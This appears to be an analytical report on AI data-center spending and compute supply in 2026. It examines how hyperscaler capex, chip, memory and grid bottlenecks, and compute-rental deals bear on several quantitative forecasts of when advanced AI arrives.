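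Most forecasters now expect spending to level off after 2027. ICICI projects that the five hyperscalers will spend $1.07 trillion in 2027, $1.18 trillion in 2028 and $1.21 trillion in 2030. JPMorgan expects AI capex of $1.4 trillion in 2027 and no growth in 2028, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026), and S&P's models assume slower growth from 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters often assume that unusual growth will end just beyond the period for which companies have announced plans, and they have underestimated growth in AI spending for years. Still, S&P and ICICI have a concrete reason to expect a slowdown this time, since capex can't stay above operating cash flow indefinitely.

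Developers' revenue could change that. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter it took in $17 billion, well above the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. If revenue kept growing nearly that fast, developers could pay for far more data centers than ICICI's flat line implies. But four hyperscalers spent more than $200 billion on capex in that quarter. To support the whole build-out, Anthropic would have to grow for years, or many other developers would need similar revenue.

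A shortage of money is more likely than engineering limits to stop growth in AI compute this decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts, found that compute can technically keep growing until 2030.

### Taking a larger share

The leading developers could keep adding compute for a while even if the industry's build-out slowed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A developer can therefore grow by buying or renting compute that others already use. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which gave it hundreds of thousands of chips that xAI had already installed.

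OpenAI's capacity shows how fast a single developer can grow:

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Growth in the year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | | disclosed by OpenAI |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 3-fold | disclosed by OpenAI |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 3.2-fold | disclosed by OpenAI |
| 2026 | 5–6 | 2.6 to 3.2-fold | outside forecasts |
| 2027 | about 12 | 2 to 2.4-fold | Epoch AI's reading of OpenAI's "low double-digit" forecast |

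OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than its electrical capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Even so, the company's plan for 2027 implies slower growth in electrical capacity than in any year since 2023.

Growth that comes from taking a larger share of the world's compute runs out quickly. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would then double in about 2.5 years and reach 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to the recent trend in chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three years, or around the end of 2028 if they started from 20% at the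 end of 2025.

From then on, the leaders could grow only about as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy. This is a stronger argument for a slowdown than the one based on lead times, because it holds even if investors stay enthusiastic and builders work quickly.

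### Epoch AI's prediction a year later

The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted in 2025 hadn't reached OpenAI by late 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, after increasing it from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI had taken its forecast's 2.2-fold growth rate from that earlier increase and expected longer lead times to push growth below that rate.

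Contrary to the argument's assumption, investors signed for the next round of data centers before they knew how much the last round would earn. The clearest evidence is the $1 trillion of leases that haven't started. Construction has also gone faster than the two to three years that Epoch AI's table allowed for a very large data center. Epoch AI's later figures show the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years.

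There are signs of the predicted strain, though. Late deliveries reduced Microsoft's capex for the third quarter to $45.2 billion, from an expected $50 billion. Moody's expects U.S. data centers to take longer and cost more than their builders planned, because chips and power are scarce. The longest wait in the table, for new chip factories, begins when a single developer's spending reaches about $300 billion, and OpenAI is far from that level. But the industry as a whole passed it some time ago, and all the developers need chips from the same few factories. So the prediction was wrong about 2026, but its most important bottleneck may not have had time to take effect.

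### What a cut would do

The table below shows the factor by which the world's stock of AI compute would grow each year if hyperscalers keep to their plans through 2027, depending on what they do with capex after that. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025. It assumes that capex grows 1.9-fold in 2026 and 1.3-fold in 2027, that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, and that nobody retires old chips.

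| Capex from 2028 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 2.0-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Stays at the 2027 level | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Halves in 2028, then stays flat | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |

With flat capex, growth in the compute stock fades over several years. If capex halves, growth slows at once, although the stock still grows by about a third each year. Retiring old chips would lower all of these figures somewhat.

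How soon spending cuts slow the growth of compute depends on what companies cut. A data center due to start construction in 2028 would open in 2029 or 2030, so canceling it has no effect on compute for a year or more. Canceling a chip order takes effect much sooner, because cloud companies can install new chips within weeks. Microsoft spent about 75% of its capex on chips and other short-lived equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. A company with that mix could slow its compute growth within a few months if its contracts allowed it.

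Developers could then protect their largest training runs for a while by giving them more of the available chips. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after total compute slows. If total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, sustaining fivefold growth in training compute for two years would require training's share to rise about fivefold. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, so their share would rise to about half, and much of the increase would come from experiments.

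The effect on AI progress would come later still, and estimates of the delay differ. Another commenter on Nesov's post guesses, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed, partly because developers would learn to use what they had more efficiently. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, he wouldn't expect progress to be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. But in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, half of the adjustment happens within months. Neither estimate is based on an actual slowdown, since there hasn't been one in the era of large language models.

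A spending cut at one company might not slow the leading developers. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its creditors would own many working AI chips and would want to rent them out. OpenAI or Anthropic could end up with more compute, as long as they could still raise money. A loss of confidence in the developers would do more damage, because they have promised to pay for many of the data centers that hyperscalers are now borrowing to build.

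## How forecasts of advanced AI use compute spending

Nearly every quantitative forecast of advanced AI assumes some growth rate for compute, and developers have to pay for most of that growth. Forecasts vary widely in how much their dates depend on the assumed rate. In the oldest of the well-known models, new inputs for spending, chip prices and algorithms moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. Newer models place major milestones around 2030, and a plausible slowdown in compute growth delays them by roughly one to four years.

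### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates of the compute required on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain does and the computation all animal brains did over the course of evolution. She weighted these estimates to form a probability distribution, then used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to project how much effective compute a developer could afford for its largest training run. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount projected for that year.

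Cotra assumed that a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. After that, spending would approach 1% of GDP and then grow only as fast as the economy. Her best-guess inputs gave a 46% chance that the compute needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. Her own median for the arrival of transformative AI was also 2050, but she moved it to 2040 two years later.

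Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* tests how much the result depends on these assumptions. The XPT was a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and its participants included superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double every 8.4 years, which gives only about $130 million in 2040. They also expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, against Cotra's 2.5. With their inputs, the chance of advanced AI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median arrival date moved to about 2090. Their forecast of spending growth was the biggest cause of the difference.

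The superforecasters' spending forecast soon proved too low. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run to date was already higher than their figure for 2024. They probably wouldn't have accepted Cotra's model, so 2090 isn't their own forecast. The model is this sensitive to spending only if transformative AI needs a great deal of compute. If the requirement is near the low end of Cotra's distribution, spending would soon meet it even if it grew slowly.

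Cotra forecast spending well, but her date for advanced AI still looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. Both forecasters were close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the measured gain was 200%. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers and had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

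As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If advanced AI needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, reaching that level would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. With threefold annual algorithmic progress and no growth in compute, it would take 25 years. Spending therefore matters a lot in this model, but someone who had predicted the data center boom perfectly would still have been wrong by about a decade.

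### Spending that responds to results

Cotra's model assumes that developers spend the same amount however well AI works, while Davidson's 2023 model lets AI progress affect investment. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, including AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI, followed by better ones that do 2%, 5% or 50%. In the model, investors notice once AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, and spending then grows faster.

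Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Closing that gap takes about seven years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but less than five if extra investment raises growth to 7.2-fold. Full automation can therefore arrive years earlier or later depending on whether AI succeeds commercially early on.

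*AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, also reviews earlier methods. It gives 2040 as the model's original date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything people can. Astral Codex Ten gives the original date as 2043. John Crox recalculated the date in 2025 and got 2030. Faster measured growth in compute and algorithms moved it from 2040 to late 2034, and a higher estimate of how much AI research existing models could already do accounted for the rest of the change.

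Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models spending as the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who runs the economy for everyone's benefit. The planner divides output among consumption, AI hardware, AI research and ordinary capital to give people the most consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. The best-known result is that investing about $25 trillion in AI today would be optimal, which is about 31 times what the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026.

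The figure is large because automation would be worth so much. Suppose automation would add $100 trillion a year to world output, and spending $25 trillion now would bring it from eleven years away to ten. At a 5% discount rate, the extra year is worth about $61 trillion today, so a planner who is certain the spending would work should go ahead. With a 40% chance of success, the planner would roughly break even. A private investor who could keep only a tenth of the gain should pay no more than about $6 trillion, even if success were certain.

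Real investors face uncertain returns, and the benefits of the research they fund go partly to people who didn't pay for it. Epoch AI says in its paper that uncertainty about returns would probably lower investment. Its model has optional settings for both factors. The standard version leaves them off, though it does include an extra cost for building capacity very quickly. The $25 trillion figure is therefore a poor forecast of spending and a poor guide to what any company should do.

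According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give a date of 2034 for AGI. If that date assumes near-optimal spending, AGI would arrive later under actual budgets. The model also leaves out data shortages and assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, an assumption that conflicts with experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

### Bending the time-horizon trend

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, starts from METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with the human brain. The forecasters guess what time horizon an automated coder would need, then extrapolate to find how much effective compute would produce it. They project the leading developer's compute, staff and algorithms until it reaches that amount. Progress in the projection slows if chips or hiring grow more slowly, and speeds up as AI helps with research.

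In December 2025, this model gave a date three to five years later than the group's previous one, which it had built for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Using Lifland's settings, the group broke down the five-year version of the change:

- Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year.
- Counting experiment compute as an input to algorithmic progress, which the old model had ignored, added another year.
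- Weaker help from AI in research before full coding automation added about two years.
- Other revised settings, mostly for time horizons, added the remaining year.

The projected slowdown in compute thus accounted for at most one of the five years. It matters more for people who expect a long wait. The AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that it projects slower growth in compute and staff further into the future, which pushes late arrival dates even later. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

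The shape of the time-horizon curve affects the forecast more than spending does. The group expects each doubling of the time horizon to come faster than the last. When Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time instead, his forecast date moved from 2029 to 2034. Thomas Kwa of METR found that varying how quickly the doublings speed up, within a plausible range, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

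### METR's simpler model

That sensitivity led Kwa to build a model without time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its main equation is:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of the software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human research labor, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at 99% automation each gets 100 times the labor it would with no automation. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much labor and compute speed up research, and a higher β means improvements get harder to find sooner. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows.

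In Kwa's model, compute both speeds up research and directly makes AI more capable. Research speed depends more on compute than on labor. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, the exponent on labor (α) is about 0.21 and the exponent on compute (ζ) is about 0.69. Ten times as much compute then speeds up research almost fivefold, while 100 times as much labor on the remaining tasks speeds it up only 2.6-fold.

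Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058. He also assumes that software starts out improving fivefold a year and that AI can already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks at the start of 2026. His median date for 99% automation is 2032. In his sensitivity analysis, the date depends most on β and on how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. He used one fixed path for compute, so the analysis doesn't show how a change in spending would affect the date.

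A rough calculation with his equations can fill that gap. With every parameter in the middle of its range, AI reaches 99% automation in late 2032, close to the published median. If compute grows fourfold a year through 2028, near OpenAI's current pace, the date is early 2031. If growth slows to 1.4-fold a year starting in 2029, about what better chips alone would provide once budgets stopped rising, the date is late 2035. Each date comes from a single run, not the median of many simulations, but the three-year delay is similar to the four-year delay Whitfill and colleagues found for month-long tasks.

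Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. By a wall he means something like compute and staff growing more slowly from about 2030, with no new breakthroughs and nothing new worth spending compute on. The slowdown in the calculation above pushes the predicted date almost to 2036.

### Extrapolating revenue

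The simplest method extrapolates revenue without modeling technology. The AI Futures Project took frontier AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, assumed it would keep growing 4.1-fold a year, and calculated that it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group calls this extrapolation somewhat silly, since every earlier technology boom leveled off, but gives it some weight because AI could in principle do any job.

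The forecast date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If revenue tripled each year, it would reach $100 trillion in late 2033, compared with 2038 if it doubled. On the original trend, revenue should have been about $50 billion a year by August 2026. Anthropic alone was taking in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, but a 40% lead over the trend brings the date forward by only three months. The $100 trillion threshold is also arbitrary. If $10 trillion were enough to indicate advanced AI, the date would be in the first half of 2030.

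In 2026 the AI Futures Project linked revenue to AI capability rather than to time. It finds that the leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a year's progress. Under this relationship, if a slowdown in data center growth cut progress to 10 points a year, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold a year instead of tenfold.

The table compares the methods. The last column gives the published effect of different compute assumptions, except for METR's model, where it gives the rough calculation above.

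| Method | What it dates | Growth of compute or spending | Date | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | Spending on the largest run doubles every 2 years to 2040 | 2050, later 2040 | About 2090 with superforecasters' inputs, including cheaper algorithms and dearer chips |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Speeds up once AI proves useful | 2040 | Late 2034 with measured growth in compute and algorithms |
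| GATE, 2025 | AGI | Chosen by a planner | 2034 | No date published for lower investment |
| AI Futures Model, updated April 2026 | Automated coder | Slows over time | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | About 1 year later with slower compute and hiring |
| METR, 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | 2.6-fold a year to 2029, then slowing from twofold | 2032 | Late 2035 if growth falls to 1.4-fold from 2029 |
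| Revenue, 2025 | Revenue of $100 trillion a year | None stated | End of 2031 | None published |

### Why the dates moved in 2026

Forecasters brought their dates forward in 2026 mostly because of what models could do, and hardly at all because of capital spending. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's revised time horizons and new results for models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Both now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

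Revenue was a secondary reason for the update, which mentions that Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year and that its coding product, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion a year within nine months of release. The update doesn't mention data center spending as a reason.

In its next update, the group moved its forecast dates only slightly, but it favored a new measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a developer's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. But measurements of today's uplift vary widely. If it were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lower bound, the same calculation would give 44 months.

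That update still used compute projections from December 2025, although capex forecasts had since risen by hundreds of billions of dollars. One of the forecasters said he had become more optimistic about capex and had accounted for this, and for other things missing from the model, only by judgment.

The *AI 2027* scenario gives a reason not to move forecast dates in step with capex. Its *Compute Forecast* assumed that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Yet when the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events in 2026, it found that overall AI progress was running at only about 70–90% of the predicted pace. The extra compute may still have helped, because the scenario also overestimated how much AI-assisted research would speed up progress.

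### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI Futures Project got similar dates for the automated coder from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons. These three methods aren't very independent, although Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because, as he put it, they had agreed independently. All three measure how useful the same few models are, mostly at coding. Claude Code raises Anthropic's revenue because it makes engineers faster, and it makes them faster for much the same reasons that Claude does well on METR's tasks. The three forecasts also use the same projections of compute and staff. The forecasters chose the settings themselves, and acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favored their existing views.

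The difference this makes is easy to calculate. If three forecasts each have a standard error of σ (sigma) years and a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If the errors of three forecasts each have a standard deviation of three years, averaging the forecasts reduces it to 1.7 years when the errors are uncorrelated. When the correlation between errors is 0.8, the average still has a standard deviation of 2.8 years, so it is hardly more accurate than a single forecast.

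Capex adds even less evidence, because model capability, revenue and capex affect one another. Better models bring in revenue, investors respond by paying for data centers, and developers use the data centers to build better models. A forecaster who sees a longer time horizon, then higher revenue, then a larger capex plan, and moves the date earlier each time may have counted one improvement three times. Capex is new evidence about the date only when it differs from what the forecast already assumed.

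A slowdown in spending could cause the forecasting methods to disagree. In 2026, spending, model capabilities and revenue all rose together, which makes it hard to tell how much each input matters. Forecasters would learn something about this if hyperscalers cut spending because of high borrowing costs while models and revenue kept improving.

### Expert panels and what they mean by AGI

Panels of experts give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the date without this assumption would be later. Forecasting platforms give dates in between. In July 2026, Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, gave 2028 for "weakly general AI" and 2032 for the first general AI system.

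The wording of a question can move these answers by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, though the two should arrive at nearly the same time. The XPT superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined mainly as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor. They gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year.

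The institute's 2050 date is for AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a far more demanding milestone than an automated coder, which only has to replace a developer's programmers. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts milestones like the institute's, and expects them soon after the automated coder. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, would arrive within three years of the automated coder. Adding three years to his mid-2030 date for the coder gives mid-2033, still about 17 years before the experts' median.

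For Lifland, the definition accounts for about three years of the nearly twenty-year gap. Part of the rest arises because the AI Futures Project, since its second update of 2026, has explicitly forecast what happens if developers go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down. Most of the remaining gap depends on what happens after AI can do all the coding. If automated coders speed up research as much as Lifland expects, a 2030 coder and a 2050 AGI are very hard to reconcile. If research still has to wait for experiments, data and new chips, someone could accept both his 2030 date for the coder and the experts' 2050 date for AGI, and two more decades of compute spending would matter a great deal.

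## How scarce chips and power are divided

In late 2026, a developer with enough money can still fail to get chips, or can get them and lack the power to run them. Chipmakers mostly serve the customers who committed earliest and for longest, and grid operators work through queues, so a late buyer often can't catch up by offering more. The forecasts above, however, treat compute as something developers get by spending money.

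Nvidia's costs have risen this year, but it is honoring the prices on earlier orders. It therefore expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). New prices will follow in the next fiscal year. Until then, customers with old orders pay less than others probably would, and demand still exceeds Nvidia's supply.

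A developer that badly needed chips could outbid the others at an auction, but in a queue it has to order long in advance, before it knows how many it will need, and it has a reason to order too many. Suppose a factory can make 100,000 chips, two developers want 75,000 each, and the factory fills orders in proportion to their size. Each developer gets 50,000. If one doubles its order to 150,000, it gets about 67,000 and its rival gets about 33,000. If the rival then doubles its order too, each gets 50,000 again, but the factory now has orders for 300,000 chips from developers who want only 150,000 in total.

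Suppliers know this happens. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures processors for Nvidia and most of its competitors, has sent teams to the United States to check whether data centers are being built and have power, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

### The tightest step

An accelerator passes through several factories. TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers. A factory then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main method for it is CoWoS. Server makers then assemble the finished parts into racks. If the industry has wafers for 120,000 accelerators, packaging for 110,000 and memory for 100,000, it can make 100,000. More wafers would not increase output, and whoever had reserved the memory would decide who got the accelerators.

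Memory is probably the tightest bottleneck in late 2026. KB Securities found that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix had less than 10 days of inventory in the third quarter (Kim, 2026, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, takes about three times as much wafer capacity as conventional memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for phone and PC memory.

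KB Securities also estimates that memory's share of AI infrastructure investment rose from 14% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. That looks too high for accelerators alone, because Nvidia keeps about three quarters of what its customers pay, which leaves about a quarter for all the parts in its products, including memory. The estimate may include a lot of ordinary memory that cloud companies buy separately. KB Securities made the estimate while arguing that the two memory makers' shares were undervalued.

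Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity are better evidence. They grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

Wafers are also scarce. TSMC's managers told investors in October that demand for AI chips was still far above supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, said the same month that her company needed a larger supply of advanced wafers and that memory would stay tight, according to Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026).

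Packaging may be loosening a little. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, described it as tight in July, with orders spilling over to other companies. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), TSMC's finance chief promised customers in October that there would be enough CoWoS packaging capacity to meet demand, though the promise doesn't show that supply has caught up. Racks seem to be the smallest problem, since cloud companies got Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation.

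### Getting to the front of the queue

The most direct way to secure supply is to commit to buying it years ahead. Of Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, and the rest later. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, from a little over $400 billion, with a gross margin of 72–73%. That implies production costs of around $200 billion, close to the commitments due that year, so Nvidia seems to have reserved roughly all the supply it expects to need. A competitor that starts looking for memory now will find much of it taken. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company used to plan one or two years ahead with its suppliers and now plans three to five.

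Buyers can also help a supplier expand. Nvidia has said it may pay suppliers in advance or give them other financial help. Its recent agreements include one worth nearly $3 billion with the chip-packaging company Amkor, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, will set aside more than 3.5 times as much capacity for Nvidia as it does now.

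Suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). It has also given $105 billion of credit support to a data center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. A developer with such a backer can get capacity that its own credit might not support, while others have to persuade lenders by themselves. Nvidia benefits because its customers are more likely to be able to afford its chips.

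Some customers design their own chips instead. Google and Amazon are increasing production of theirs, and TrendForce expects Meta to deploy many more of its own in 2027, according to Evertiq. These companies avoid Nvidia's profit margin and the wait for its chips, but they still face the shortage because in-house chips need the same kinds of wafers, packaging and memory. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that customers need the most advanced manufacturing processes whichever option they choose, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

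### Renting from a rival

A developer that can't wait for new capacity can rent it from another company, even a direct competitor. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, Memphis data centers that xAI had built for its own model, Grok. xAI's owner, SpaceX, competed directly with Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic a threat to Western civilization that February.

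Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX gave it more than 300 megawatts of power and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). Anthropic promptly doubled how much subscribers could use Claude Code in a five-hour period. Some subscribers had been moving to OpenAI's competing product because of the old limits, so Anthropic would have lost customers during a few months without enough chips.

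Anthropic and SpaceX have since changed the terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the original price, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) compares the notice terms in the two companies' filings. The higher total, up to $84.5 billion, comes from a Reuters report carried by iFeng's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

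| | As SpaceX described it, May–June | As Anthropic described it in its own filing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, less in the first two months | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements |
| Total | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $84.5 billion |
| Notice | 90 days, from either side | 90 days, from either side |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
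| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

Anthropic pays a lot for this. The original $15 billion a year would be 1.8 times what Epoch AI estimates a one-gigawatt site costs its owner each year, even if Anthropic had received the full gigawatt.

Anthropic also depends on a competitor, SpaceX, for chips. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic is only for* (2026) reports that SpaceX asked for the short lease because it may want the chips back if its own needs rise sharply. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, compared with the roughly $46 billion it expects to pay under longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). A further $213.8 billion of arrangements are conditional or can end early, and nearly all of that spending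 falls after September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic could lose the chips months before their replacements arrived.

SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic probably increased the total amount of useful computing, because chips that SpaceX was using poorly went to a company that could use them well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it couldn't make the data*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of delays on the links and mismatched chips. SpaceX told investors it had enough compute left for its own models.

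### Waiting for the grid

Developers over-order electricity even more than chips because requesting it costs little. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centers, had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for over 474 gigawatts, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The state's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts.

Most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). For a one-gigawatt site, that is $50 million, or about 0.13% of the $38 billion it costs to build. A developer that hasn't decided where to build can easily afford to hold places in the study for several sites.

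On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a grid connection and paused approvals until it was complete. His stated reasons included affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for local communities (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero and stopped letting data centers of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power. It sent 461 projects a survey of more than 250 questions (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). An energy researcher at the University of Houston thought the questions about finances and ownership might drive developers away.

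When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 302 gigawatts from Batch Zero, about 60% of the capacity it sorted. It placed only 66 gigawatts in the top tier, and that placement is conditional. Those 66 gigawatts are still more than 70% of Texas's record peak electricity demand.

In September, Abbott ordered a second pause, on environmental permits. Its end in mid-November led to reports that Texas had lifted its freeze, but as of November 28, ERCOT had given no public notice that it was connecting data centers again. ERCOT's findings are due by December 10, and state regulators plan to discuss them a week later. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Abbott lost his bid for reelection in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to keep data centers on hold until legislators pass stricter rules.

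Regulators' staff have proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of their own connection. It would also let ERCOT give a customer's reserved capacity to someone else in some circumstances, which would discourage customers from holding capacity they aren't using.

Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Sites that rely entirely on their own generators may not fall under Abbott's August order, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). The pause therefore gives developers a reason to burn gas on site, which many residents oppose.

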